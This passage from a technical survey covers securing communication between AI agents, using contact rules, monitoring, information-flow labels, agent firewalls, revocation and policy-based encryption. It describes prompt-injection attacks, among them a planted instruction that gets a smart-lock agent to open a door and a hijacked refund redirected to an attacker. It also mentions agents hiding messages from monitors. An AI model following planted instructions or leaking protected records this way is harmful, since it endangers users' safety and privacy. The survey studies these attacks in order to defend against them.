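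Monitoring, the third defence, would be better at catching this. A separate program checks each of the Provider's answers against the request and the database. It detected every attack in the experiment after a short delay and kept about 95% of the throughput. But somebody trustworthy has to run the monitor, which can read all of the Provider's traffic, and H and A may already have exchanged messages before it raises an alarm.

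An operator can also combine these defences by putting sensitive agents on a strongly protected part of the Provider and monitoring the rest. With one part in ten strongly protected, the average delay was 0.63 seconds. The hospital's own requests would still be slow, because only other agents' faster requests lower the average.

A simpler precaution is for each agent to check its own policy even after the Provider has approved the contact. A compromised Provider could still reveal H's address to A, but H would refuse to talk. If the agents also exchanged credentials, H could evaluate G for itself, provided it had the current version of G. The network's operator would then need evidence that H's software applies G, because the hospital could remove that check.

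Direct checks can also be fast and private. *AAP* (2026), a draft posted with the IETF, requires the receiver to verify an agent's identity token locally, without contacting a registry. This keeps the contact private from registries and allows it to proceed during a registry outage. But the receiver might accept a token after its issuer has withdrawn approval. The draft's example token is valid for one hour, so the receiver could be relying on information up to an hour old.

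Direct checks are worst at counting across the system. L knows how many sessions it has with H, but not how many H has with other laboratories. MAGIQ partly solves this for a planned task that involves several agents. The owner signs one value that covers a separate message chain for each agent, so H could be allowed 100 messages split equally among ten laboratories and couldn't use one laboratory's share for another. The signature doesn't limit how many such tasks H starts, though, so somebody still has to keep a central count.

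Even a central count covers only one Provider. Syros and colleagues say SAGA could support several Providers if someone first designed the protocols between them. Until then, an agent registered with two Providers could get a separate allowance of sessions from each.

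## What keeps information within the rule once agents are talking?

In the original example, the contact rule blocks the hospital's agent H from talking to the advertising broker's agent A, but a patient record can still reach A through the laboratory's agent L, which may talk to both.

Checking L and A more carefully wouldn't help, because their attributes are the same whether L has just read a patient's blood results or a list of opening hours. The stricter G, which covers connected groups, would stop the leak, but only by barring all communication between L and A, including harmless conversations. The alternative is to let them talk but restrict what L may pass on.

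In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) measured how often information spreads this way when no agent is malicious. They ran 485 tasks involving protected details, such as diagnoses and account numbers, first with two agents and then with larger teams. In teams of seven, a protected detail reached at least one of the added agents in 35.3% of tasks with a central coordinator, 44.1% when every agent could message every other, and 49.9% in a hierarchy. The share of tasks with any leak stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, so the larger teams mainly changed where the information went.

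These figures probably include some sharing that a real organisation would have approved, because the researchers gave none of the added agents permission to see the details. Leakage also depended on the software used to connect the agents, differing by a factor of about 150 between frameworks with the same layout.

### Labels that travel with the data

One repair is to attach a label to the record, such as "health", and require every message to carry the labels of all the data that went into it. Let λ(m) be the set of labels on message m, and C(r) the set of labels that receiver r is certified to handle. An agent may send m to r only if:

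λ(m) ⊆ C(r)

The sign ⊆ means that the receiver's set must contain every label on the message. L has a health-data certificate, so C(L) = {health}, while A has no certificate and C(A) is empty. H may therefore send the record to L, but L may not send it to A. L may send its public price list to anyone because the list has no labels.

The contact rule still decides whether two agents may open a session, and the label rule then applies to each message. An enforcement point needs only a message's labels to apply the label rule, not its text. However, the hospital must trust the software that labels L's messages, since L could otherwise remove the label and send the record. Hardware attestation could show that the right software is running.

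Security engineers call this approach information-flow control. Its best-known form is the Bell–LaPadula model, developed in the 1970s for military computers. The model gives each user or program s and each file o a level of secrecy, and has two main rules:

s may read o only if level(s) ≥ level(o)

s may write to o only if level(s) ≤ level(o)

The first rule stops a clerk from reading top-secret files. The second stops a general's program from copying a top-secret file into one the clerk can read, even if somebody has tampered with the program. The second rule is useful for agents because a hostile message could lead L to copy out a record that L was allowed to read.

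If public information has level 0 and health data level 1, then H and L work at level 1 and A at level 0. A can't read the record, and L can't write to A. Taken strictly, this also stops L from sending A its price list. The label rule above is more lenient because it depends on what went into each message, but somebody has to keep track of what went in.

Labels can also show how trustworthy information is. *SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that keep information between requests, pairs Bell–LaPadula with the Biba model, in which untrustworthy information should not influence actions that require trustworthy input. Under such a rule, L could read a message from A but could not run code in response to it.

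### SEAgent and the smart lock

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in a smart home. The user installs a web-browsing agent from an unverified source. The agent contains hidden instructions to ask the smart lock's agent to open the front door before every search. The browsing agent can't operate the lock itself, but the lock's agent opens the door when asked.

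Their defence, SEAgent, labels the parts of the system in advance:

| What gets the label | Label | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | What the tool acts on | Local, external, physical |
| Tools | Type of action | Read, write, execute |
| Tools | Sensitivity | Low, moderate, high |
| Tools and databases | Privacy | General, personal |
| Tools, databases and agents | Integrity | Trusted, unfiltered |

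While the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph with an arrow for each message, tool call and result. Whenever an agent calls a tool, SEAgent checks the graph's paths against its policies. One policy blocks any path that starts at an unfiltered agent and ends at a tool of moderate or high sensitivity, however many agents are in between. In the smart home, the path runs from the browsing agent through the lock's agent to the unlocking tool, so SEAgent blocks the call.

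Other policies can ask the user for a decision. If no policy matches, the call goes ahead, so SEAgent offers no protection on paths its policies don't cover.

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that agents read. The attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. The result is strong, but the researchers had written the policies for these kinds of attack, and people had checked the labels.

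SEAgent's effect on ordinary work was mixed. In one test, it wrongly flagged only two tasks, both because it labelled Wikipedia as unfiltered. In another, which also used SEAgent's memory system, it made the correct tool call 68.29% of the time, compared with 72.97% for an unprotected agent. The gap was much larger on tasks with two tools, where SEAgent was correct 50.00% of the time and the unprotected agent 74.39%.

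There is much less evidence about groups of agents. The smart lock attack was a single case study, and the researchers switched off the labels and policies when they measured how well agent teams performed, so the results don't show how often SEAgent would block legitimate cooperation.

SEAgent would also need changes to protect the patient record. The laboratory's copy would have to treat a message to an outside agent as a tool call and check it before L sent it. One of SEAgent's policies stops agents from emailing sensitive personal data, but this could prevent A from forwarding the record only if the broker ran SEAgent too, and by then A would already have the record.

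### Checks across several tool calls

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach, with a central server that checks each tool call before the agent carries it out. The server can apply written rules, consult a language model or ask a person. Its rules can refer to the agent's identity, the tool, the destination and the history of the session. For example, a rule could let an agent read patient records and send email, but block email to outside addresses once the agent has read a record.

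This works if one agent both reads the data and sends it in the same session. In the hospital example, H reads the record from the database and L sends it to A, so the server would have to connect the histories of two agents. SEAgent's graph connects them, but Luo and colleagues leave protection for multi-agent systems to future work and report no tests of how well AgentGuard stops attacks.

Another drawback of fixed labels on tools is that the same tool can serve good and bad purposes. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that should refund $1,500 to Bob but reads a planted instruction to pay Eve instead. Both payments use the same tool. In MetaPermit, a language model answers five fixed questions about each call, such as whether its details match the user's request, and ordinary software decides from the answers. No malicious calls got through in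 the tests, but the decision still depends on the model's answers, which could be wrong.

### Firewalls between agents

A firewall can limit what L receives, since L can't pass on information it never had. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for a personal assistant that deals with an outside company's agent. The paper's first version reported that leakage of private data in a travel-planning test fell from 70% to less than 2%.

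A later version has two firewalls. The first turns each incoming message into a fixed set of fields, such as a price and a date, and an ordinary program checks that every value is allowed. If a hotel's name contains an instruction, the assistant receives only a label such as "hotel_3". The second firewall makes the user's data less precise before the assistant receives it, for instance by replacing a full address with "London region". This firewall has no access to the outside agent's messages, so they can't influence what detail it removes.

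The later version also tests newer models and adds insurance and real estate, for a total of 864 attacks. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-5 in travel planning.

| Firewalls in use | Attacks to obtain private data | Attacks to manipulate the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.51% | 55.32% |
| Data firewall only | 29.33% | 30.77% |
| Message firewall only | 20.67% | 1.09% |
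| Both | 7.77% | 3.26% |

Across all three domains, the success rate of privacy attacks fell from 84.68% to 10.20% for GPT-5 and from 72.89% to 16.77% for Claude Sonnet 4, so the original figure of under 2% was too low as a general estimate. With the firewalls, the assistant's travel plans were usually no worse and often better, perhaps because the assistant had fewer distractions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception and completed somewhat less of the task.

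Most of the remaining privacy failures involved too much detail. The assistant might mention rock climbing and scuba diving when "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough. Vague facts, such as a region, a rare allergy and the dates of a trip, can also identify someone when combined. Fixed fields suit bookings better than open-ended work such as writing code, where more of the message has to be free text.

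The firewalls protect a conversation between two agents but don't control what the outside agent does afterwards. H could use them to send L a sample number instead of a patient's name, but L would still need a label rule for the results.

Ogundoyin and Ikram tested a filter that looks for protected details in a message, checks whether each recipient may have them, and disguises or removes them if not. The filter reduced disclosure from 96.7% to 29.25%, close to the 28.3% achieved by removing every detected detail. But it kept 94.1% of the permitted disclosures, compared with 20.5% when every detected detail was removed.

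In 95.5% of the remaining disclosures, the filter had failed to detect the protected detail. This is a good reason to label records in the database, before any agent rewrites them. The filter also needs information about who the recipient will be, which the agents' activity logs showed only for direct messages and reads from shared memory.

Labels and filters apply only to declared channels, so they miss the hidden messages Schroeder de Witt warns about, which agents can put in permitted text or leave in a shared environment.

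### How cautious labels spread

Suppose L reads one patient record and ten public articles, then writes a summary. The summary may contain nothing about the patient, but it is hard to be sure, because a language model mixes everything it reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) says the only safe assumption at present is that the output carries every label found on the inputs:

λ(output) = λ(input₁) ∪ λ(input₂) ∪ … ∪ λ(inputₙ)

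One health label is therefore enough to label the whole summary. If the record stays in L's memory, the label also applies to everything L writes later, a problem known as label creep. Suppose 5% of L's jobs involve a patient record. After 20 jobs, the chance that L has never read one is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. After 50 jobs it is about 8%, so L can probably no longer send A even a price list.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of label creep without language models. The simulated agents made tool calls that depended on one another, and some calls introduced a sensitive label. An agent that received labelled information kept the label permanently. The researchers measured the share of calls that carried the label, since a cautious rule might block those calls.

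Labels spread further when messages had to pass through other agents. In tasks with 20 calls, four of them sensitive, a network with a central coordinator had about five percentage points more labelled calls than one with direct links between all the agents that needed to communicate. A ring had about three points more. This is a drawback of removing links to slow the spread of bad behaviour, because agents then have to relay more messages. End-to-end encryption might help, since a relay that can't read a message doesn't need to take on its label.

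Using more agents also reduced label creep, because each agent saw less of the task. But connecting every pair requires n(n − 1)/2 links, so going from 5 agents to 20 increases the number of links to monitor from 10 to 190. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also helped. For example, a laboratory could have one agent for patient results and another for prices, and let only the second talk to the broker.

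None of these designs eliminated label creep, even with the ideal set of links. The simulation may exaggerate the problem for agents that start each job with an empty memory, and the researchers have not yet tested real workloads.

Another approach is to keep sensitive data out of the model's view. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a system that can store data in labelled variables. The model can then work with a variable's name without reading its contents. In the hospital example, L could forward "result 1" to H without seeing the result, so L's other messages wouldn't need the health label. This doesn't help if L has to interpret the result.

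### Lowering a label

Some useful information has to come from sensitive data. Suppose the laboratory wants to tell the broker how many blood tests it performed last month. The number comes from patient records, so it carries the health label and L can't send it. Declassification, an authorised lowering of a label, would allow L to release the number.

The hospital added the label, so L should not be able to remove it on its own authority. The hospital could instead approve a small program that calculates a monthly total and releases only that number. The approval should limit how often the program runs. If A could request a new total at any time, it could compare the totals before and after a patient's visit and learn whether that patient had a test.

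*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* discusses a system that asks a source whether a draft is approved for release and accepts only "yes" or "no". The format prevents the source from adding hostile instructions, but a "yes" is meaningless if the source has no authority to approve the release. Software can also lose the terms of a valid approval. For example, a person may approve sending one summary to Alice, and the system may turn this into a general permission to send email. The email service would then accept a message to Bob that nobody had approved.

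A language model could judge whether a text is safe to release. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses a separate model that is given only the sensitive records and the proposed output. That model can recognise a record that L has paraphrased, which a search for exact names or numbers would miss. However, if the model wrongly approves the output, the record gets out. For monthly totals, a fixed program is safer because people can inspect it beforehand.

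### Expiry and revocation

A session can also become unsafe after it starts, for example if the laboratory loses its health-data certificate. The simplest protection is an expiry time, like the one on SAGA's tokens. Revocation ends access sooner, but only once the enforcement point receives the revocation notice.

Revocation may also have to cover more than one grant. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that lets an agent keep access as long as at least one independent chain of authorisation is valid. If two hospital departments have each authorised L, cancelling one department's grant would leave the other in force. Keeping the other grant is sensible when one department finishes its work, but if L is compromised, the hospital needs to cancel both.

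What revocation can achieve depends on how far things have gone:

| Situation when the hospital revokes access | Effect of revocation |
|---|---|
| L has not yet read the record | L can no longer read it |
| L has stored the record | L keeps its copy unless another control removes or restricts it |
| L has asked another service to send the record | The service must cancel the request, if it still can |
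| A has received the record | Revocation can't retrieve it |

Sometimes the hospital won't know which situation applies. If a booking request times out just before the hospital revokes the agent's access, the agent can't try again, but the laboratory may already have made the booking. The hospital should check whether it did before sending another agent, or the patient could end up with two appointments.

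### When an agent changes during a session

Suppose L passes G because it has no internet access, then gains a web browser ten minutes into the session. The fingerprint of its tools would no longer match its certificate, but the mismatch would go unnoticed until the enforcement point checked again. If H sends one record every ten seconds and the enforcement point checks every five minutes, L could receive up to 30 records after gaining the browser. Checking before each message would prevent this.

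A tool's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while still accepting the same inputs. The paper suggests describing the data each tool may read, the recipients it may send data to, and the changes it may make. A new recipient would then trigger a new decision about whether to allow the tool. If the tool runs on someone else's servers, this depends on the provider keeping the description up to date.

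If L's model version changes, the enforcement point could pause the session until L presents a certificate for the new version, then reapply the contact rule.

Ending the session doesn't remove patient records L already has, so L's gateway should check the labels on everything L has stored before it enables the browser. If it finds patient records, it could refuse to enable the browser, delete the records first, or give the browser to a fresh copy of L with an empty memory. If the gateway also applies the label rule to every web request, L can keep both the records and the browser, but cautious labelling may block most of its browsing.

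## Can encryption itself enforce the rule?

The methods described so far depend on a program that checks a request or a message and can refuse it. If an attacker takes over or bypasses that program, the message arrives in readable form. Some kinds of encryption build the rule into the keys instead, so an agent the rule excludes can't read the message even if no program checks it.

This works fairly well for P_s and P_r, the demands the two agents make of each other. It works less well for G, the system-wide rule about the pair. Access is also hard to withdraw once an agent has its keys.

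### Encrypting to attributes

With ordinary public-key encryption, the hospital's agent H has to know exactly which agent it is writing to. Attribute-based encryption lets H write to every agent with certain attributes, including agents it has never heard of. It has four operations:

1. Setup: an authority creates a master secret key, which it keeps, and a public key, which it publishes.
2. Key generation: the authority checks an agent's attributes and uses the master secret key to make a private key for them.
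3. Encryption: H uses the public key to encrypt a message under a policy, such as "health-certified AND (hospital OR laboratory)".
4. Decryption: an agent applies its private key to the ciphertext, which is the encrypted message. It recovers the message only if its attributes satisfy the policy.

Cryptographers call this the ciphertext-policy form. H chooses the policy, so the encryption enforces P_s.

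In the key-policy form, which Attrapadung, Libert and de Panafieu describe in *Expressive Key-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption with Constant-Size Ciphertexts*, the sender attaches attributes to the ciphertext and the receiver's key contains the policy. For example, H could label a message "blood test", and the laboratory's agent L could have a key that opens only messages with that label. In most such schemes, the ciphertext grows with the number of attributes. Budzys, Liu and Michalas (2026) point out in *Hidden Elo* that the sender decides who can read what in the ciphertext-policy form, while the authority decides in the key-policy form.

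The key-policy form doesn't enforce P_r, because anyone with the public key can attach any label to a message. H could label its messages with its own attributes, and L's key could require the label "hospital", but the advertising broker's agent A could also write "hospital". Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *PriSrv+*, a paper on how wireless devices find each other, that combining the two forms doesn't solve this problem.

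### Splitting a secret into shares

A toy example shows how a ciphertext can contain a policy. All its arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Suppose the secret that unlocks H's message is 7 and the policy is "health-certified AND (hospital OR laboratory)". H's software randomly splits 7 into two shares, 4 and 3. It attaches the 4 to "health-certified" and the 3 to both "hospital" and "laboratory".

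| Agent | Health-certified? | Hospital or laboratory? | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's agent, L | Yes | Yes | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| An insurer's agent | Yes | No | Only the 4 |
| Another hospital's agent | No | Yes | Only the 3 |
| The broker's agent, A | No | No | Nothing |

One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. The insurer's agent has the 4, but the other share could be any number from 0 to 10, so all 11 secrets are still equally likely. In longer policies, each AND splits a number in the same way, and each OR copies it.

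The insurer's agent and the other hospital's agent could defeat this version by pooling their shares, although neither satisfies the policy. Real schemes prevent this by putting a different random number, r, into each agent's key. In the scheme that Yang and colleagues use, simplified here, the value that unlocks the message is αs, where α is part of the master secret and s is the secret that H's software splits. The general part of an agent's key gives it αs + rs. The part for each attribute gives it that attribute's share multiplied by r. L can then compute:

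(αs + rs) − (4r + 3r) = αs

This works because 4 + 3 = s. If α = 6, L needs 6 × 7 = 42, which is 9 modulo 11. With r = 2, L gets 56 − 14, which is also 42.

Now suppose the insurer's agent has r = 3 and the other hospital's agent has r = 5. Their pooled shares come to 4 × 3 + 3 × 5 = 27. Subtracting 27 from the insurer's general part, 63, leaves 36, or 3 modulo 11. Subtracting it from the hospital's, 77, leaves 50, or 6 modulo 11. Neither is 9, so the agents still can't decrypt the message.

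If the agents knew their random numbers, they could divide them out. In the real scheme, all these values are exponents, which agents can combine but not extract. They combine them with a pairing, a function e that multiplies hidden exponents:

e(gᵃ, hᵇ) = e(g, h)ᵃᵇ

Not every published scheme takes this precaution. Öztürk, Saran and Doğanaksoy (2023), in *Modified Attribute-Based Authentication for Multi-Agent Systems*, mention an earlier scheme that other researchers broke through collusion and impersonation. In their own scheme for vehicle networks, every holder of an attribute has the same credential for it. A certified agent could therefore give an uncertified one a working copy. The copy helps only agents the sender has also named as recipients, so the scheme still depends partly on a list of names.

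### No way to say "not"

Policies in PriSrv+ can use AND and OR but not NOT, so an agent can never lose access by gaining an attribute. To exclude agents that have internet access, H's policy therefore has to require a separate "no internet access" attribute, which the authority has to certify.

This creates a problem when L gains a web browser, because L's key for "no internet access" doesn't stop working.

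### When both sides set a policy

*Match Me if You Can* (Ateniese, Francati and colleagues, 2018) introduced matchmaking encryption, in which the sender and the receiver each set a policy that the other must satisfy. The receiver can decrypt the message only if both policies hold, so the encryption enforces P_s and P_r together. If decryption fails, the receiver learns only that there was no match.

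The two agents don't need to be online at the same time. In Help Net Security's *Cryptographic breakthrough allows using handshake-style encryption for time-delayed communications*, Ateniese compares the method to a spy leaving a message behind a rock. H could leave a test order on a shared server for whichever certified laboratory agent starts up an hour later, without trusting the server to choose the right one.

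Yang and colleagues' version, called FEME, gives the sender a key too. The authority issues it for the sender's attributes. FEME then hides each message behind a mask with three factors:

mask = M₁ × M₂ × M₃

The receiver can compute M₁ only if its own attributes satisfy the sender's policy, and M₂ only if the attributes on the message satisfy the receiver's policy. M₃ is correct only if the sender used a genuine key for those attributes. A has no key for "hospital", so if A falsely wrote "hospital" on a message, the receiver could not decrypt it.

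Researchers disagree about whether matchmaking encryption is practical. The efficient scheme in Ateniese and colleagues' paper works only when each agent names the other. *Identity-Based Matchmaking Encryption without Random Oracles* describes the same setting, in which a failed match hides the text, the sender's name and the name the sender was looking for. This protects privacy well, but it still relies on a pair of name lists, like MAGIQ's. Budzys and colleagues consider matchmaking encryption impractical because it needs strong assumptions, and schemes based on weaker assumptions support only a limited number of queries.

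FEME suggests that this is too pessimistic. With four attributes on each side, encrypting a message on a desktop computer took 18 milliseconds and decrypting it took 27. But FEME does not hide the names of attributes, and its security proof covers only attackers who use the underlying mathematics in a restricted, idealised way. It is probably practical enough for first contact between agents, with somewhat weaker guarantees than those in the original definition.

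### An intermediary that reads nothing

Matchmaking encryption doesn't stop H from sending a patient record to A if both are willing, because H can choose a policy that A satisfies. Access control encryption, which cryptographers introduced in 2016, also limits what an agent can send.

Every message goes through an intermediary, which transforms it without reading it or learning who sent it. If the rule allows the pair, the receiver can decrypt the result. If not, the result is random and useless to the receiver. In simplified form, the intermediary computes:

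output = m + k × d

Here m is the message and k is a random number that the intermediary picks each time. The value d is zero only if the sender has the right key for that receiver. Suppose m is 7, again working modulo 11. If d = 0, the output is 7 whatever k is. If d = 2 and k = 4, the output is 15, which is 4 modulo 11, and the receiver can't recover m without knowing k. The intermediary does the calculation on encrypted numbers, so it never sees m or d.

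Access control encryption is one way to enforce G. Its original motivation was the Bell–LaPadula rule against passing secrets down to a lower level. The first construction that used only standard assumptions had overhead that grew in proportion to the number of roles, which would be a serious drawback in a network with thousands of them. *Access Control Encryption for Equality, Comparison, and More* (Fuchsbauer, Gay and colleagues, 2017) gives efficient constructions for some simpler rules, including one that checks whether a value lies in an interval.

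The hospital's G can take that form. Agents that can send to the internet get level 0, agents that can read patient records get level 2, and agents with neither permission get level 1. G then allows exactly the pairs whose levels differ by at most one. H and A are two levels apart, so their messages come out as noise. An agent with both permissions would get no keys, since G blocks it from everyone.

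However, the encryption makes no difference if H can reach A by a route that bypasses the intermediary. A dishonest intermediary could also pass messages on without transforming them. An ordinary enforcement point has the same two weaknesses and is much simpler, so access control encryption is mainly useful when the intermediary should not find out who is talking to whom.

### Signatures that only permitted pairs can make

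*Unlinkable Policy-Compliant Signatures for Compliant and Decentralized Anonymous Payments*, by Badertscher, Sedaghat and Waldner, describes a scheme that enforces the rule through signatures. An authority checks each user's attributes, and the user's public key contains them in hidden form. To send something, the user signs it for a particular recipient's public key. A valid signature can exist only if F(x, y) = 1, where F is the system-wide policy, x is the sender's attributes and y is the recipient's. Anyone can check the signature, and the check reveals only that the pair satisfies the policy.

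The method is for payments, where a regulator might allow transfers only between certain countries while users want to keep their residence private. But F has the same form as G without the context, and the general version of the scheme can express the hospital's rule. Let u be 1 for an agent that can read patient records and 0 otherwise, and let w be 1 for an agent that can send to the internet. G allows a sender s and a receiver r if:

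(u_s + u_r) × (w_s + w_r) = 0

For H and A this is (1 + 0) × (0 + 1) = 1, so no signature is possible. For H and L it is (1 + 0) × (0 + 0) = 0, so H can sign. Multiplying out the brackets gives u_s·w_s + u_s·w_r + w_s·u_r + u_r·w_r. This is the inner product of a list that depends only on the sender, (u_s·w_s, u_s, w_s, 1), and one that depends only on the receiver, (1, w_r, u_r, u_r·w_r). Badertscher and colleagues' prototype checks whether an inner product like this is zero.

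The prototype is slow, but it is written in Python and an optimised version would be faster. With lists of five attributes, the smallest size tested, signing took about 3 seconds and checking about 4.5 seconds. Public keys took up 79 KB and signatures 42 KB. Each further attribute added about a third of a second to signing and slightly more to checking, so a list of 50 would take roughly 18 seconds to sign and 23 to check.

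Badertscher and colleagues also built two faster schemes for narrower sets of policies. Signing took under 2 seconds and checking took about 1.6, and signatures were 16 KB regardless of the number of attributes. One scheme covers separable policies, which have the form S(x) ∧ R(y), where S is a condition on the sender and R is a condition on the recipient. A separable policy can't express the hospital's G. H may send to L, so S must accept H, and L may send to A, so R must accept A. The policy would then also let H send to A, which G forbids.

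The other scheme uses a table of which roles may send messages to which, and the three levels above would fit in that table. For most such tables, though, the scheme hides attributes from outsiders but not from other participants.

Unsigned messages can still arrive, so either the receiver or a relay has to reject them. A relay is the better place for this check because the broker, as the receiver, is unlikely to reject a patient record just because H hadn't signed it. The relay can check signatures without learning either agent's attributes, and other people can repeat the check afterwards to see whether it let any unsigned messages through.

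### Which part of the rule each method enforces

| Method | Enforces | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext-policy encryption | P_s | P_r and G |
| Key-policy encryption | The authority's limits on what the receiver can read | P_r, because senders can attach false labels, and G |
| Matchmaking encryption | P_s and P_r | G, unless the authority writes it into the keys |
| Access control encryption | G, if all traffic goes through the intermediary | P_s and P_r, unless they are part of G |
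| Policy-compliant signatures | G, if a relay or the receiver rejects unsigned messages | P_s and P_r, unless they are part of G |

The exception for matchmaking encryption could be useful because, in FEME, the authority knows the receiver's attributes when it makes the key containing the receiver's policy. It could add "the sender can't read patient records" to the policy in A's key, whatever the broker wanted. The authority would have to certify this as an attribute of senders, and nobody seems to have tested this.

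None of these methods deals well with the context, c. A key can include a date, but it can't respond to a security alert that begins this afternoon, so the operator would have to block the traffic by ordinary means.

### Who reveals their attributes first?

Attributes can be sensitive. Suppose H tells only certified laboratories that it treats HIV patients, and L shows its certificate only to hospitals that treat such patients. Both would be willing to work together, but neither will reveal its attribute first.

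Li (2006), in *Privacy Enhanced Automated Trust Negotiation*, studied this problem for strangers on the internet. In automated trust negotiation, two parties take turns showing each other credentials, starting with harmless ones. Each disclosure may satisfy the other party's conditions for showing something more sensitive. Li describes three ways this can fail even though both parties' real requirements are compatible. One is the deadlock between H and L. Another is that showing a credential reveals all of it, so a person who only needs to prove that they are over 21 also reveals their address. The third is that the policy may be secret, as when a bank doesn't want to explain exactly who qualifies for a cheap loan.

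Li's remedies include oblivious attribute certificates, which let L use an attribute without showing it. The certificate contains a commitment to the attribute's value, a, hidden by a random number, t, that only L knows:

C = gᵃhᵗ

Suppose a is 1 if L may handle health data and 0 if not. H picks a random number y, encrypts its message with the key (C/g)ʸ, and sends L the encrypted message and hʸ. If a = 1, then C/g is hᵗ, so the key is hᵗʸ, which L can compute by raising hʸ to the power t. If a = 0, the key also contains g⁻ʸ, which L cannot compute. H takes the same steps in both cases and never learns which applied.

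Li also describes a protocol that breaks the deadlock by letting two parties find out whether their policies are compatible without showing each other their credentials or policies. Matchmaking encryption avoids the deadlock too, because H and L can each set a condition on the other within one encrypted exchange. All these methods reveal more when contact succeeds than when it fails. For example, if L answers H's question about a blood test, H can infer that L could read the question and so has the certificate.

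### PriSrv and PriSrv+

The most developed test of these ideas comes from wireless networks, where phones and printers routinely broadcast their presence to unknown devices. *PriSrv* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the full version of a 2024 conference paper, lets a device and a service each set a policy for the other. Each has public attributes, such as a domain name, and private ones, such as a device number. A device first compares the public attributes, which quickly rules out most services. The private attributes become readable only if both public policies are met.

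This means that anyone nearby can read the public attributes and might use them to track a device. PriSrv+, the successor, hides the values of all attributes and shows only their names. It works in four steps:

1. The service broadcasts a message encrypted with FEME. It contains the service's details and a public value for a Diffie–Hellman key exchange.
2. A client compares the attribute names with its own and discards the message if they can't match.
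3. Otherwise the client tries to decrypt it. If this works, the client sends an encrypted reply with its own policy and key-exchange values.
4. The service decrypts the reply and sends a confirmation. Both sides then compute the same session key.

Attribute names alone can reveal a lot. Yang and colleagues give the example of a private network for journalists, whose policy includes "Journalist Type: Investigative" and "Focus Area: Government Corruption". PriSrv+ hides "Investigative" and "Government Corruption" but still broadcasts "Journalist Type" and "Focus Area", which could be enough to attract attention. Blander names would help if everyone in the network agreed on them.

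The table gives computing times at the highest security level tested.

| Device | PriSrv, broadcast | PriSrv, authentication | PriSrv+, broadcast | PriSrv+, authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 0.203 s | 0.673 s | 0.021 s | 0.158 s |
| Laptop | 0.287 s | 0.854 s | 0.029 s | 0.202 s |
| Phone | 0.483 s | 0.972 s | 0.049 s | 0.228 s |
| Raspberry Pi | 1.188 s | 2.711 s | 0.121 s | 0.636 s |

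PriSrv+ finishes both phases in under a second even on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The data also shrank, from 538 KB to 63 KB for the broadcast and from 539 KB to 66 KB for authentication. More attributes make it slower, and with 25 or 50 attributes and policies of up to 27 shares, the client took 0.59 seconds on average on a laptop.

PriSrv+ sends about 129 KB across its two phases, compared with 89 KB to set up a session in MAGIQ and 2 KB in SAGA. That hardly matters for two agents in data centres, but it is awkward for Bluetooth Low Energy, where devices have to split each message into many pieces because the standard payload is 31 bytes.

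These figures are somewhat optimistic because the highest security level tested was 100 bits, which would take around 2¹⁰⁰ steps to break. New systems usually aim for 128 bits, which would need larger numbers and more time. Unlike MAGIQ, PriSrv+ would also not be secure against a large quantum computer, which could break the pairings it uses.

Anonymity also makes it hard for the service to identify a client that floods it with requests. Yang and colleagues suggest making every client solve a small computing puzzle first, which would take an honest client little computing time but an attacker a lot.

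### Taking a key back

If the laboratory loses its health-data certificate, an ordinary enforcement point can block L's next request. But L's attribute key would keep working, because decryption doesn't require anyone's permission, so L could still read every new message that H encrypts for "health-certified" agents.

PriSrv+ has no built-in way to revoke keys, but Yang and colleagues list several it could adopt. The simplest is an expiry date. H would encrypt for "health-certified, 5 December", and the authority would give L a new key each day while its certificate was valid. L could then read new messages for at most a day after losing the certificate. By the desktop timings, making a full set of FEME keys takes about 19 milliseconds, so replacing the keys of 1,000 agents would take about 19 seconds. Even hourly replacement looks practical. The bigger drawback is that the authority has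 to be online, and an outage longer than a key's lifetime would cut off every agent.

L keeps its expired key and can still open anything encrypted for that day, including messages it intercepted but had not yet read. Proxy re-encryption can help with records on a shared server. The server converts each record to a new key without being able to read it.

Server-assisted revocation is faster because L needs a server's help with every decryption, and the server refuses once L has lost its certificate. But this again requires an online program that can refuse requests, which the encryption was supposed to make unnecessary.

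Öztürk and colleagues' scheme also relies on a membership list outside the encryption. A trusted group manager deletes a vehicle from the list, and receivers then reject its messages. The vehicle keeps its keys, so the deletion works only if receivers check the current list.

### An authority that can read everything

The authority in an attribute-based scheme can make a key for any set of attributes, including all of them, so it can read every message encrypted with the scheme or give someone else a key that can decrypt them. In FEME, it can also make sender keys and pose as the hospital. SAGA's Provider has much less of this power because it never receives the keys that agents use for their conversations.

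PriSrv+ assumes that the authority is fully trustworthy, but its design somewhat limits the damage a dishonest one could do. The agents use attribute-based encryption only for the handshake and then switch to a fresh Diffie–Hellman key. An authority that only listens can read the handshake but can't compute that key. To read the conversation, it would have to interfere during the handshake and pose as each agent to the other. Agents that use attribute-based encryption for every message don't have this protection.

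Policy-compliant signatures have a similar weakness. According to Badertscher and colleagues, someone who controls the issuer can create keys with any attributes and then work out everyone else's by testing whom each key can send to. They propose dividing the issuer's work among several servers so that no single server can do this. *Registered Matchmaking Encryption* (Francati, Huang and Venturi, 2025) goes further for matchmaking encryption by using registered encryption, in which agents make their own keys and register only the public halves, so no authority has a master secret.

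### A broken scheme

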